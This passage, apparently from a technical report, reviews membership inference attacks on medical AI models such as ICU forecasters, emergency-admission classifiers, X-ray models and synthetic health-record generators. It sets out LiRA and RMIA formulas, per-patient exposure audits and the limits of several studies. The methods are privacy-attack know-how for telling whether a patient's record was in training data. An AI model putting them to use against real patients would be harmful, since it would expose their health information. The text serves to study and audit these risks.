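The version above is an online attack, in which some reference models train on the record under attack. An attacker who obtains Helen's chart has to train new models before testing it. An attacker with many charts needs less computation per patient, because the same reference models work for all of them. Each model trains on a random half of the records, so every record is "in" for half the models and "out" for the others.

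An offline attack uses only models trained without the target record, so the attacker can train them once and test any later chart immediately. Offline LiRA calculates how often such a model would predict the record at least as well as the target model does. In Helen's example, the target model's loss of 0.92 is 2.25 standard deviations below the "out" average, and only about 1.2% of models trained without her record would do at least as well. The attacker does not learn how well a model trained on her record would have done.

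Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models in most tests. Each took about six minutes to train on the small photographs, or roughly a day for all 256 on one machine. Using more than 64 models improved the attack little. With fewer models, the attack worked better if it used one standard deviation for all records, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate a separate one for each record. The attack worked equally well when the reference models shared no training images with the target, but it caught fewer members at low FPRs when the reference models' images came from a different source.

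The photograph classifiers had overfitted considerably. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* repeated the test on models trained more carefully:

| Training of the photograph classifier | Accuracy on new images | Online LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Offline LiRA: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original test | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
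| The same, starting from a model trained on other images | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the offline attack does no better than chance. The attacker also has to choose a cut-off without knowing the target model's scores on its training data. When the attacker copied the cut-off from reference models and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR against the model in the second row averaged 0.033%. At that rate, if 1% of the candidates were members, about a third of the "member" labels would be wrong.

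### The Robust Membership Inference Attack

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, wanted an attack that works with very few reference models. Their Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) also compares the target record with other people's records:

fit(x) = p(x) under the target model / average p(x) under the reference models

score(x) = share of other records z for which fit(x) / fit(z) ≥ γ

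Again, p(x) is the probability a model gives to the actual outcome, and γ, which is at least 1, sets how clearly x must beat z. Suppose the target model gave Helen a 90% chance of survival, the reference models gave her 80% on average, and she survived. Her fit is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. If this equals or exceeds the fit of 970 out of 1,000 other patients, her score with γ = 1 is 0.97. An attacker who labels as members all patients with a score of at least 0.97 should expect an FPR of about 3%.

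The average in the first formula should include equal numbers of models trained with and without the record. Offline RMIA has only the "out" models, so it estimates the full average as

½ × [(1 + a) × average p from "out" models + (1 − a)]

With a = 1/3, an "out" average of 0.60 becomes 0.73 to account for the higher probability a model would give the record after training on it.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on the same small photographs. The table shows attack AUC:

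| Reference models | Offline LiRA | Online LiRA | Offline RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | – | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

RMIA reached nearly all of its average power with one reference model. More models still improved its most confident labels. At an FPR of 0.01%, the TPR rose from 1.2% with one model to 4.2% with 127. The attack also needs many other records to work best. The AUC of its online version fell from 0.69 with 25,000 records to 0.65 with 250.

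Carlini and colleagues found that offline LiRA's TPR was at most 20% lower than the online version's at an FPR of 0.1%, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much weaker results from offline LiRA using the original code. RMIA looks like the better choice for an outsider with a few models trained on public intensive-care data.

### Trends and repeating patterns

Koren and colleagues looked for better signals instead of better reference models, comparing the trends and repeating patterns of the real and predicted curves. They attacked six types of forecasting model, using EEGs from 32 patients and ECGs from 600 people. They reported relative AUC gains of 3% to 26%, averaged over forecast lengths, compared with an attack that used only the mean squared error.

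At an FPR of 1%, some gains were much larger. Against PatchTST, a transformer with 3 million parameters, repeating patterns raised the TPR from 7% to 63% on EEG and from 34% to 99% on ECG. Against DLinear, a linear model with 800 parameters, no combination of signals raised the TPR above 7%. Size alone does not explain the differences, because attacks on a network with 34,000 parameters had an average AUC of 0.83 on EEG but 0.56 on ECG.

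The attacker in these tests knows some members and uses them to train a second model. This could inflate the EEG result. The 450 member windows came from about 14 training patients, about 30 each, and the second model received a description of the real curve as well as the forecast. If windows from the same patient were in both the second model's training and test samples, it could have learned to recognise that patient's brain waves, regardless of what the forecasting model had memorised. This explanation is less plausible for ECG, where the members came from about 255 people.

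A later study, *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025), adds to the doubt. It ran the same kind of attack, with the same settings, on recordings from the same EEG collection, and the attack's AUC was at most 0.56. An LSTM (a recurrent network) was the only model type that both studies attacked on EEG. The AUC against it was at most 0.53 in the later study, while Koren and colleagues reported an average of 0.83. The two studies trained and tested their models differently, so the gap has several possible causes.

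### From windows to patients

Johansson and colleagues applied LiRA and RMIA to forecasting models. In each of five runs, they drew 100 patients with hospital EEGs and used 20 to train the forecasting model, 20 to decide when to stop training, 20 as non-members and 40 as the attacker's own data. Each patient contributed 60 seconds of EEG from three electrodes, measured 250 times a second. The model received 100 readings and forecast the next 20. Moving this window forward one reading at a time produced 14,881 windows per patient.

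The study attacked two models, the LSTM and N-HiTS, a newer network that forecasts at several time scales. Each attack used 64 reference models. The study also introduced its own attack, Deep Time Series (DTS), in which a neural network learns from the reference models' forecasts what a forecast for a member looks like. A patient's score was the product of the scores for all of that patient's windows.

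The table shows the results against N-HiTS, using the best signal or design for each entry:

| Attack | Windows found at 0.1% FPR, online | Windows found at 0.1% FPR, offline | Patients found with no false positives, online | Patients found with no false positives, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 7.4% | 1.0% | 100% | 22% |
| RMIA | 3.4% | 2.4% | 100% | 42% |
| DTS | 23.3% | 2.1% | 96% | 27% |

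LiRA missed more than 90% of training windows at this FPR, but it separated all training patients from all other patients in every run. A developer who tested only single windows would have badly underestimated the risk to patients.

Against the LSTM, the best online attack found only 41% of patients. N-HiTS leaked more and was also more accurate, with an average absolute error on new patients about 30% lower than the LSTM's. The attacks were also weaker on a second dataset, the hourly electricity use of 100 households, where the best one found 73% of the training households. Johansson and colleagues suggest that EEGs are more distinctive than household routines.

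The small number of non-members and the choice of cut-off limit what the 100% means. Each run had only 20 non-member patients, and finding no false positives among 20 people is compatible with a true FPR of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Combining the five runs lowers this bound, but not to the level an attacker would need to search a large population. The experiment also used a cut-off that excluded every non-member in the test, and a real attacker could not have known where to set it.

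Early stopping did not prevent all overfitting, although Johansson and colleagues say it effectively did. The average absolute error of N-HiTS was 79% higher on test patients than on training patients. Some of this gap is hard to avoid with 20 training patients.

The online attack also had unusually good reference data. Each of its reference models trained on 20 of the 40 patients under test, so on average it shared half its patients with the target model. An outsider with Helen's chart could add her record to a public dataset and train models with and without it, but would not have the hospital's other training patients. The hospital has them all, so the online result is more relevant to an internal audit than to an outside attack. An outsider's success would probably be closer to the offline figures. These varied widely between runs, and RMIA's 42% had a standard deviation of 31 percentage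 points.

### How weak evidence adds up

If a window's score is 1.2 times as likely when the patient is a member, that score is weak evidence of membership. But likelihood ratios from independent windows multiply, so eleven such windows give a ratio of 1.2¹¹, or about 7.4. This would raise a 10% chance of membership to 45%.

Suppose more generally that window scores follow a bell curve and that members score 0.3 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. Averaging n independent windows shrinks the random variation by a factor of √n while the difference between the groups stays the same. If every pair of windows from a patient has a correlation of r, the n windows contain only as much evidence as

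n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that number can never exceed 2, however many windows the attacker has:

| Windows | Independent: AUC | Independent: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Correlation 0.5: AUC | Correlation 0.5: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.3% | 0.58 | 0.3% |
| 11 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 0.61 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 46% | 0.62 | 0.4% |

In real data, neighbouring windows are more correlated than distant ones, so the true values lie between these columns. Neighbouring EEG windows share 99 of their 100 input readings and 19 of their 20 forecast readings. In intensive care, the seven windows from Helen's 72-hour stay forecast only 48 different hours, and the four from her later 60-hour stay forecast 36. Her eleven windows therefore forecast 84 different hours, equivalent to three and a half separate 24-hour forecasts.

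Windows from the same patient can be related even when they do not overlap, because a patient who is easy to forecast on Monday is often easy to forecast on Wednesday. The threshold attack then classifies the whole stay as a member's. Reference models correct for much of this shared difficulty, so combining windows should help more when the attack uses them.

Johansson and colleagues multiplied the window scores as though they were independent. This did little harm to their ranking, because every patient had the same number of windows. It would be a serious mistake in intensive care, where some patients stay two days and others two weeks. If DTS gave every window a 60% probability of membership, the product would be 0.36 for a patient with two windows and less than 0.004 for one with eleven, so the patient with more evidence of membership would rank lower. An attacker could avoid this by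 multiplying likelihood ratios, adjusted for overlap between windows, or by comparing only patients who stayed equally long.

### Longer forecasts, more people, shorter records

Johansson and colleagues varied the forecast length and the number of people in tests on the electricity data, again with N-HiTS. As forecasts lengthened from 5 to 80 hours, the attacks generally exposed more windows. For whole households, DTS kept improving with length, while LiRA peaked at about 20 hours. A 24-hour intensive-care forecast is therefore well within the range where length helped the attacker, though hourly electricity readings don't have the gaps found in a patient's chart.

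Leakage fell when they increased the number of training households from 10 to 20 and then to 40, as the leverage formula would suggest.

On the EEG data, they tested how much of a patient's record the attacker needs and found that a small fraction of the windows was enough for strong results. But they chose those windows at random from the whole minute. Five percent of the windows is 744, each with 120 readings. Scattered over 15,000 readings, they would together contain more than 99% of the recording. The test therefore does not show that an attacker could succeed with three seconds of EEG, or with the first few hours of Helen's stay.

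### From 20 patients to tens of thousands

Each EEG patient supplied 5% of the training data. Fracarolli and colleagues' MIMIC-III model was trained on 28,791 stays, so an average stay supplied about 0.003%. If a record's effect shrank in proportion to its share of the data, it would be about 1,400 times smaller, and an attack on most patients would be hopeless.

Their results rule out such a steep decline. Even the simple threshold attack labelled training windows as members 3.55 times as often as test windows. A large transformer can fit many patients closely. The electricity test stopped at 40 households, so it cannot show how fast leakage falls between 40 and 28,791 people.

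Intensive-care patients are probably harder to attack than EEG patients because of the type of data. An EEG patient provided 14,881 windows of complete measurements, while each MIMIC-III stay that was long enough provided about 16 mostly empty ones. EEGs also carry a lasting personal pattern that the model can learn from one part of the minute and use in another, whereas blood pressure and lactate change with illness and treatment.

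A larger cohort could make offline attacks more effective. Johansson and colleagues think their offline attacks did badly partly because the attacker's 40 patients differed so much from the model's 20. Two random groups of 20,000 intensive-care patients would resemble each other far more closely. The attacker would still need patients from a similar hospital. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained their reference models on a different image collection, every attack became weaker, although RMIA remained the strongest.

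No one appears to have published a LiRA or RMIA attack on an intensive-care forecasting model, so any figure for patients is an extrapolation. The threshold attack's AUC for single MIMIC-III windows was at least about 0.74. Helen has eleven windows, with 84 forecast hours over two stays. If these carried as much information as three and a half independent windows, and scores were normally distributed, combining them would raise the AUC to about 0.89. If her windows all carried the same information, it would stay at 0.74. Reference models could raise either figure, as they did for clinical notes. These figures are averages over all patients, and even 0.89 would be far from the perfect separation in the EEG test.

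## Which patients are most exposed?

In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Moritz Knolle says, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." If ten patients in 10,000 have an attack AUC of 1 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.5005. A developer who saw only that average would conclude that the model leaks nothing, yet an attacker could identify those ten patients almost every time.

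Knolle and colleagues measured each patient's exposure in seven medical datasets. None contains intensive-care records, and nobody appears to have published a patient-by-patient audit of an intensive-care model. The closest dataset is MIMIC-IV-ED, which comes from the emergency department of the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's records. Each record describes one emergency visit with 64 features, and the model estimates whether the hospital will admit the patient. Helen Marsh's visit would be one row containing her age, her complaint and her vital signs on arrival, but not the hourly measurements later taken in intensive care.

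### Seven datasets, 200 models each

| Dataset | Records | Patients | Records per patient | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | 2.1 | Admission to hospital |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 5.8 | 14 findings |
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 3.5 | The same 14 findings |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | 18.5 | Breast density |
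| PTB-XL | 21,799 ECGs | 18,869 | 1.2 | Types of heart disease |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | 1 | Eye diseases |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | Unknown | Counted as 1 | Benign, malignant or no tumour |

For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data for 100 of them. In early experiments they had split the data by record instead, so a model that had not trained on one of a patient's visits might have trained on another, very similar visit by the same patient. This made the attacks look less successful than they were.

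In every dataset, a small group of patients was far more exposed than the rest, and some had attack AUCs close to 1, even though attacks on all the records together did little better than guessing. The TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, a common way to look for rare but severe leaks, did not show how exposed these patients were, because it also pools all the records. Careless training does not explain the results. The models in the main test were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and Knolle and colleagues kept the version of each that performed best on new data.

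### The attack AUC of one record

The attack on a single record uses the same score as LiRA, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Its AUC is then

attack AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

As in LiRA, μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the "in" and "out" scores. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the hospital admitted Helen. Models trained on her visit have an average score of 2.6, which corresponds to a 93% probability of admission, and the others average 2.0, or 88%. If the standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups, the means are two standard deviations apart, and

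attack AUC = Φ(0.6 / √(0.09 + 0.09)) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

A doctor would hardly care whether the screen showed 88% or 93%. The attack succeeds because models within each group give such similar predictions that a small shift stands out. If the predicted log-odds within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2, the same shift would give an AUC of only 0.64.

An AUC of 0.92 is still some way from certainty. The table assumes bell curves of equal width and shows how often the attack would recognise one patient as a member, across models trained on that patient's record:

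| Attack AUC | Distance between the means, in standard deviations | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 2.0 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 83% | 58% |

Knolle and colleagues count an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect success. At 0.95, an attacker who accepts one false positive in a hundred would miss the patient half the time. TUM wrote in its announcement, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), that some patients "could be linked to the models with near‑100 percent certainty", but this fits only patients whose AUC is very close to 1.

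An auditor also knows more than an attacker, because with 200 models the auditor can see where both bell curves lie for every patient. An attacker has one released model and must estimate the curves from reference models, usually trained on other people's data. If those estimates are good, the attacker can still tell which patients have well-separated curves, and so which "member" labels to trust.

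### Does reusing one dataset exaggerate the risk?

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, the most detailed technical response to the audit, argues that training the models this way inflates the attack AUC. Two random halves of the same dataset share about half their patients, so models trained on them resemble each other more than models trained on separate samples of the population would. As a result, the standard deviations in the formula are too small.

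When the training set contains half the available data, the simplest correction doubles both variances. Helen's AUC falls from 0.92 to Φ(1.00), or 0.84, and her TPR at an FPR of 1% falls from 37% to 18%. A patient whose AUC was 0.99 still has an AUC of 0.95 and remains highly exposed.

The correction worked well on images of tissue samples but overcorrected on a table of census data. Some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training, which does not depend on how patients are sampled and needs no correction. MIMIC-IV-ED is also a table, so the right figure for Helen is probably between 0.84 and 0.92. A more careful correction estimates the variation from training and the variation from patient sampling separately, but it requires training models on samples from pools of different sizes.

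Whether to correct the figure depends on the attacker. The corrected figure applies to an outsider who knows nothing about the other training patients. The uncorrected figure applies to someone who already has the whole dataset and wants to know which half the developers used, because that is the situation Knolle and colleagues measured.

The response does not reject their measure. It recommends considering the per-record AUC as an alternative to the TPR at a very low FPR, which would take far more than 200 models to estimate for each patient separately. However, the AUC may miss a leak that occurs in only a few training runs.

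### From records to patients

Each patient's score is that of their most exposed record, so a patient with 18 mammograms has 18 chances of a high score, compared with one chance for a patient with a single ECG.

Part of this advantage is luck. With 100 models in each group, the estimated AUC of a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors for 18 such records were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.57. The real figure should be lower, because the same 200 models score all of a patient's records, so the errors tend to be correlated. Luck of this size could make the ranking of ordinary patients less reliable, but it could not produce an AUC of 0.95.

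A larger problem with using a patient's highest record score is that it assumes the attacker has that record. If one of Helen's visits is highly exposed and the attacker has only the other, her patient-level score is a poor measure of her risk from this attack. An attacker who doesn't know which record is exposed can test them all, but each test adds a chance of a false positive. At a cut-off with a 1% FPR for each record, an attacker who tests 18 independent records of a non-member has a 17% chance of wrongly labelling at least one "member". Reference models can reduce this problem by helping the attacker estimate in advance which record is likely to give the clearest answer.

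The maximum can also understate the risk because it discards the patient's other records. Several weak signals together may identify a patient whose strongest record alone would not.

The patients exposed by the one model a hospital releases may not be those most exposed on average across training runs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* repeated LiRA across training runs on photographs, traffic signs and shoppers' purchases. The records the attack labelled as members at very low FPRs changed considerably from run to run. Rankings by likelihood ratio were steadier, but a single run did not reliably identify the few highest-ranked records. A list of exposed patients from one run could therefore leave out people whom the next version of the model would expose.

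### Larger models and other kinds of model

Knolle and colleagues tested the effect of model size on skin photographs and chest X-rays, but not on emergency records. The table shows how many skin photographs had an attack AUC of at least 0.95:

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of photographs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | None | 0 |
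| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| The same type of transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

They attribute this to greater model capacity, but the largest jump occurs between two transformers of the same design, when the images have four times as many pixels. A sharper image contains more detail unique to one patient. By analogy, an intensive-care model that receives 131 variables every hour might expose more patients than one that receives 64 facts about a visit, but nobody has tested this.

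On the skin photographs, the transformers exposed more patients than the convolutional networks but were also more accurate, so a developer would have to choose between accuracy and privacy. On chest X-rays, the transformers exposed fewer patients than they did on the skin photographs, but still more than the convolutional networks. They were also less accurate, so choosing one would increase the risk to patients without producing a better model. Pre-training on ordinary colour photographs probably helps less with grey X-rays.

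For emergency records, the type of model matters a great deal. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, a follow-up to the audit, again trained 200 models of each type on random halves of the patients. They then counted the training visits for which including the patient changed the prediction by a statistically significant amount:

| Model trained on MIMIC-IV-ED | Training visits with a detectable change |
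|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.5% |
| Neural network (tabular ResNet) | 3.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.8% |

A random forest averages many decision trees, so it shares their weakness when leaves hold few patients. Hospitals often use forests for tables of patient data, so the result matters more in practice than the comparison of image models.

An attack can fail even when a change is detectable. With 100 models in each group, a shift of half a standard deviation is 3.5 standard errors and would usually be detectable, yet it gives an attack AUC of only 0.64, so the 93.5% is not the share of patients an attacker could identify. The 3.6% for the neural network is reassuring about most patients, because even an auditor with 200 models found no clear effect for the remaining 96%.

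### When the attacker has only part of the record

The audit also tested attackers who lacked most of a patient's emergency record. Knolle and colleagues kept 20 of the 64 features and set the other 44 to zero:

- age and sex
- ten yes-or-no entries for common complaints, such as chest pain, cough or fever
- temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and both blood pressure values
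- a pain score and the triage nurse's rating of urgency

Some patients still had high attack AUCs when the attack used incomplete records against models trained on complete ones. The attacker would also need to know whether the hospital admitted the patient, because the attack score is the model's confidence in the actual outcome.

Anyone who saw Helen's triage sheet would have almost everything on this list. Her husband would know her age, her complaint and the outcome, but probably not her oxygen saturation or urgency rating, so the test does not show that he could carry out the attack from memory.

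The single ECG lead that still exposed some patients was lead I, which is similar to the signal recorded by smartwatches that take ECGs. The result is therefore more troubling than it would be for a signal found only in hospital files, although a watch recording made on another day would be a different record from the one in the training data.

The follow-up by Knolle and colleagues suggests that a record from another day can sometimes reveal that a patient was in the training data. They trained models on patients' earlier emergency visits and then submitted later visits by the same patients. Training on the earlier visits detectably changed the prediction for 2.25% of 65,402 later visits with the random forest, 0.12% with the neural network and 0.04% with logistic regression. The largest change was 16.7 percentage points. With ECGs, they detected changes in the predictions for some recordings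 made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

An attacker with the chart from Helen's second stay might therefore learn that developers had trained the model on data from her first. Judging by the emergency figures, this would rarely work, except perhaps against a random forest. Even then, a detectable change is often too small for the attacker to decide confidently whether a patient's data was used.

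### Groups with more exposed records

To compare groups, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest attack AUCs and checked whether each group supplied more of them than its share of the dataset would suggest:

relative change = (observed number − expected number) / expected number

Records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in the top 1% at 2.26 times the expected rate, an increase of 126%. A random Medicaid record had about a 2.3% chance of being in that group.

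| Group | Dataset | Relative change | Chance that a record is in the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid patients | Emergency visits | +126% | 2.3% |
| Black patients | Emergency visits | +31% | 1.3% |
| Patients with cancer | Emergency visits | +18% | 1.2% |
| Suspicious finding | Mammograms | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Benign finding | Mammograms | +60% | 1.6% |
| Extremely dense breasts | Mammograms | +755% | 8.6% |
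| Almost entirely fatty breasts | Mammograms | +90% | 1.9% |

The differences among emergency records are modest in absolute terms, since nearly 98% of Medicaid records are outside the most exposed 1%. The difference is much larger for mammograms. Those with a suspicious finding, which is especially sensitive information, were almost 13 times as likely as the average mammogram to be among the easiest to identify as members, even though the models predicted breast density and never received the tumour findings.

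Rarity is the most likely general explanation, and it fits the leverage formula, in which unusual patients gain most from being in the training data. Across all the comparisons, most groups with large excesses made up less than 20% of their dataset's records. But the correlation between group size and excess was only weak to moderate, so being in a small group does not by itself make a patient highly exposed.

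The number of visits per patient could also explain the Medicaid result. Medicaid patients in the United States tend to visit emergency departments more often than people with private insurance, and a model may learn more about a person from six similar visits than from one. Knolle and colleagues compared one characteristic at a time and did not adjust for the number of visits. They acknowledge a similar problem in the mammograms, where differences in breast density probably distort the comparison by race.

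The comparison also counts records rather than patients, so a few patients with many visits could supply many of the most exposed records in a group. Five of the six comparisons on emergency records were statistically significant, but the tests treat each record as separate evidence and so probably overstate how certain the differences are. Repeating the analysis with one record per patient would address both problems.

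The 18% increase for cancer is a poor guide to Helen's exposure because it averages over everyone with a cancer diagnosis, including people who came in with a sprained ankle. If she is highly exposed, it is more likely because of an unusual combination, such as lymphoma, septic shock and an outcome that the other patients' records would not predict.

### The attack on two public X-ray models

The RMIA attack on two public chest X-ray models, described earlier, had an AUC of 0.61 against the Stanford model and 0.65 against the Boston one.

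Knolle and colleagues used 25,000 images from each hospital, which counted as members for that hospital's model and as non-members for the other.

Using different hospitals for members and non-members can make an attack look successful when the model has leaked nothing. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated a similar problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They examined eight published tests of attacks on large language and image models and beat the best reported result in each without querying the models. In a test based on Wikipedia, the members were older articles and the non-members newer ones. Counting words identified 94.7% of members at an FPR of 5%, while the best attack on a model had identified 43.2%.

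The X-ray test partly guards against this because it uses the same images twice, with opposite labels. A rule that ignored the models and always scored Stanford images higher might have an AUC of 0.61 in the first test, but its AUC in the second would then be 0.39. The actual AUCs were both above 0.5, so a fixed difference between the images cannot explain them both.

The attack may instead be detecting which hospital an image came from, rather than whether the patient was in the training data. A model trained at Stanford may be more confident about any image from Stanford's scanners and patients, including images outside its training data. The reference model, trained on Spanish X-rays, can correct for images that are hard for every model, but not for the target model's higher confidence on Stanford images.

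Comparing Stanford images that the model trained on with Stanford images that it did not would separate the two effects. Jie Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can measure how well an attack works in practice without such non-members. The X-ray test therefore gives little idea of how many patients the attack would identify.

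The main audit avoids this problem, because chance alone decided which patients each of the 200 models trained on.

### Patients who return to the same hospital

Memorisation can harm a patient even if nobody attacks the model. Hospitals often use models on the population that supplied the training data, so a model may be used to assess someone whose earlier records it was trained on. In the follow-up, Knolle and colleagues simulated this by training models with and without returning patients' earlier records and comparing the predictions for those patients.

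Models trained on a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a condition absent from those records when the patient returned with it. In one example, a patient with three normal ECGs in the training data returns with a heart attack, and the model gives the heart attack a lower probability than it would have without those ECGs. When a patient's health had not changed, the same models were more accurate than models trained without that patient, so a hospital's own tests could overstate the models' accuracy.

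The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and Knolle and colleagues chose later records with many new conditions, so the simulation does not show how often they would occur in practice. It also tested the model without a doctor who might catch its errors. A hospital could protect these patients by not using the model on them, but de-identification makes them hard to identify.

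## Do models that generate or continue patient histories leak too?

Some models trained on hospital records produce patient data instead of a risk score or a forecast. A generator invents complete hospital stays for fictional patients, which a hospital can share with researchers in place of real ones. A history model takes the beginning of a patient's record and continues it with likely diagnoses, drugs and test results. An imputation model fills in missing values in a patient's chart.

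How an attacker uses Helen Marsh's chart depends on the type of model. If a hospital publishes synthetic stays but keeps the generator private, the attacker can only check whether any of them look suspiciously like hers. With a history model, the attacker enters the first part of her record and compares the continuation with what really happened. With an imputation model, the attacker blanks out some of her measurements, lets the model fill them in and calculates the error, much as in an attack on a forecast.

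### Synthetic stays

Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested four generators. GHOSTS trains two networks against each other, one to make records and one to tell them from real ones. HALO works like a language model. KoVAE compresses real records and learns to rebuild them, and Diffusion-TS turns random noise into a record in many small steps. The researchers trained each generator on between 25 and 21,057 MIMIC-IV stays and used it to produce 20,000 synthetic ones. Each stay consisted of 2,592 numbers, covering nine variables such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose at ten-minute steps over 48 hours.

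Most of the nine attacks rely on the fact that an overfitted generator produces stays very similar to those it was trained on:

1. Compress every stay, real or synthetic, to 40 numbers that summarise it.
2. Measure the distance from Helen's stay to the nearest synthetic ones.
3. Label her a member if the distance is small.

A patient who recovered smoothly from surgery will have many synthetic neighbours anyway, because many real patients look like that. Some of the attacks correct for this by calculating

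score = density of synthetic stays around the record / density of real stays around the record

For the lower half of the formula, the attacker needs real stays from somewhere else.

The table shows the attack AUC for one of the attacks that use distance alone:

| Training stays | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | GHOSTS | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
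| 100 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3,667 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With more than 500 training stays, all nine attacks performed at or very close to chance. Diffusion-TS was the most vulnerable model when trained on few stays because its synthetic stays were much closer to its training stays than to other real ones.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues also tried two sources of real stays for the attacks that need them, held-out MIMIC-IV stays and 8,348 stays from eICU. With small training sets, both sources worked about equally well, so an outsider would not need any records from the Boston hospital. With larger training sets, the attacks performed at chance with either source, so the comparison is uninformative there.

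### Could the attacks have missed a leak?

To check the attacks, Zhumagambetov and colleagues replaced the synthetic stays with the real training stays, as though the generator had copied everything. An attack that fails this check cannot detect even complete copying. Six of the nine attacks passed, with an AUC of 1.00 on all 21,057 stays. One attack that estimates the densities with a neural network never rose above 0.50, regardless of the number of stays. Another, which trains a classifier to separate synthetic stays from real ones, was at chance with 250 or more stays. A third fell from 0.93 with 100 stays to 0.53 with all of them. The chance-level results of these three attacks on large training sets are therefore not evidence of privacy.

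The other six attacks show that the generators were not copying stays on a large scale. A generator could still leak less directly, for example by producing slightly more stays with Helen's pattern of collapse and recovery than it would have without her record. Detecting this would probably require reference generators trained with and without her record, which none of the nine attacks used.

The audit also reports only averages over all stays, and an attack that does no better than chance on average can still succeed almost every time against a few patients. The true- and false-positive rates don't reveal such cases, because they come from a single cut-off that labels half of all stays as members. The audit excluded stays shorter than 48 hours and those with no value for one of the variables, and it tested measurements and personal details separately. Zhumagambetov and colleagues acknowledge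 that the threshold of 500 may shift for more complex data. Their conclusion that such synthetic data can be regarded as anonymous is too strong for patients with unusual stays, whom the audit did not examine separately.

Leakage also depends on the dataset. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested three other generators, and attacks on all three did no better than chance on MIMIC-IV. On AI-READI, a research dataset about type 2 diabetes, the attack AUC was 0.501 for EMR-WGAN, 0.544 for RLSyn and 0.601 for EHRDiff. EMR-WGAN leaked least, but its synthetic data was also the least useful, with a classification AUC of 0.747 compared with about 0.87 for the other two.

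Published privacy tests are hard to compare because developers use the name "membership inference" for different methods. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) reviewed four generators that work like language models and found that membership inference was the only privacy test reported for all of them. For PromptEHR, the test trains a classifier on the predictions of a reference model. For RawMed, which uses MIMIC-IV and eICU, the test counts the positions at which a real record differs from the nearest synthetic one. This count could miss a near-copy whose events are all shifted one row later, because almost every position would then differ.

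### Continuing a patient's history

A history model represents a record as a sequence of tokens, each standing for an event, a measurement or a gap in time. Helen's sequence might begin with her age, an emergency admission, lymphoma, a gap of several minutes and a lactate in the highest tenth of all values. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

A model may continue a patient's history accurately using only general medical knowledge, so a test for memorisation has to compare its continuations for training patients with those for similar patients left out of training.

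Tonekaboni and colleagues made this comparison for EHRMamba2, a history model trained on MIMIC-IV. Their membership test used 10,000 samples and up to 1,024 tokens of each patient's record. They scored each sample by the average log-probability of the tokens that were least likely under the model, since almost any model can predict the routine ones. Members scored slightly higher than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant.

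They also tested whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses. They removed all codes directly related to the diagnosis from the start of a patient's record, had the model continue the record many times and counted how often the diagnosis appeared. For mental illness, the AUC for telling patients with the diagnosis from those without it was 0.60 when the model received only basic details such as age, and 0.72 with the first 50 codes. There are no comparable figures for patients outside the training data, so it is unclear how much these results reflect memorisation rather than medical knowledge.

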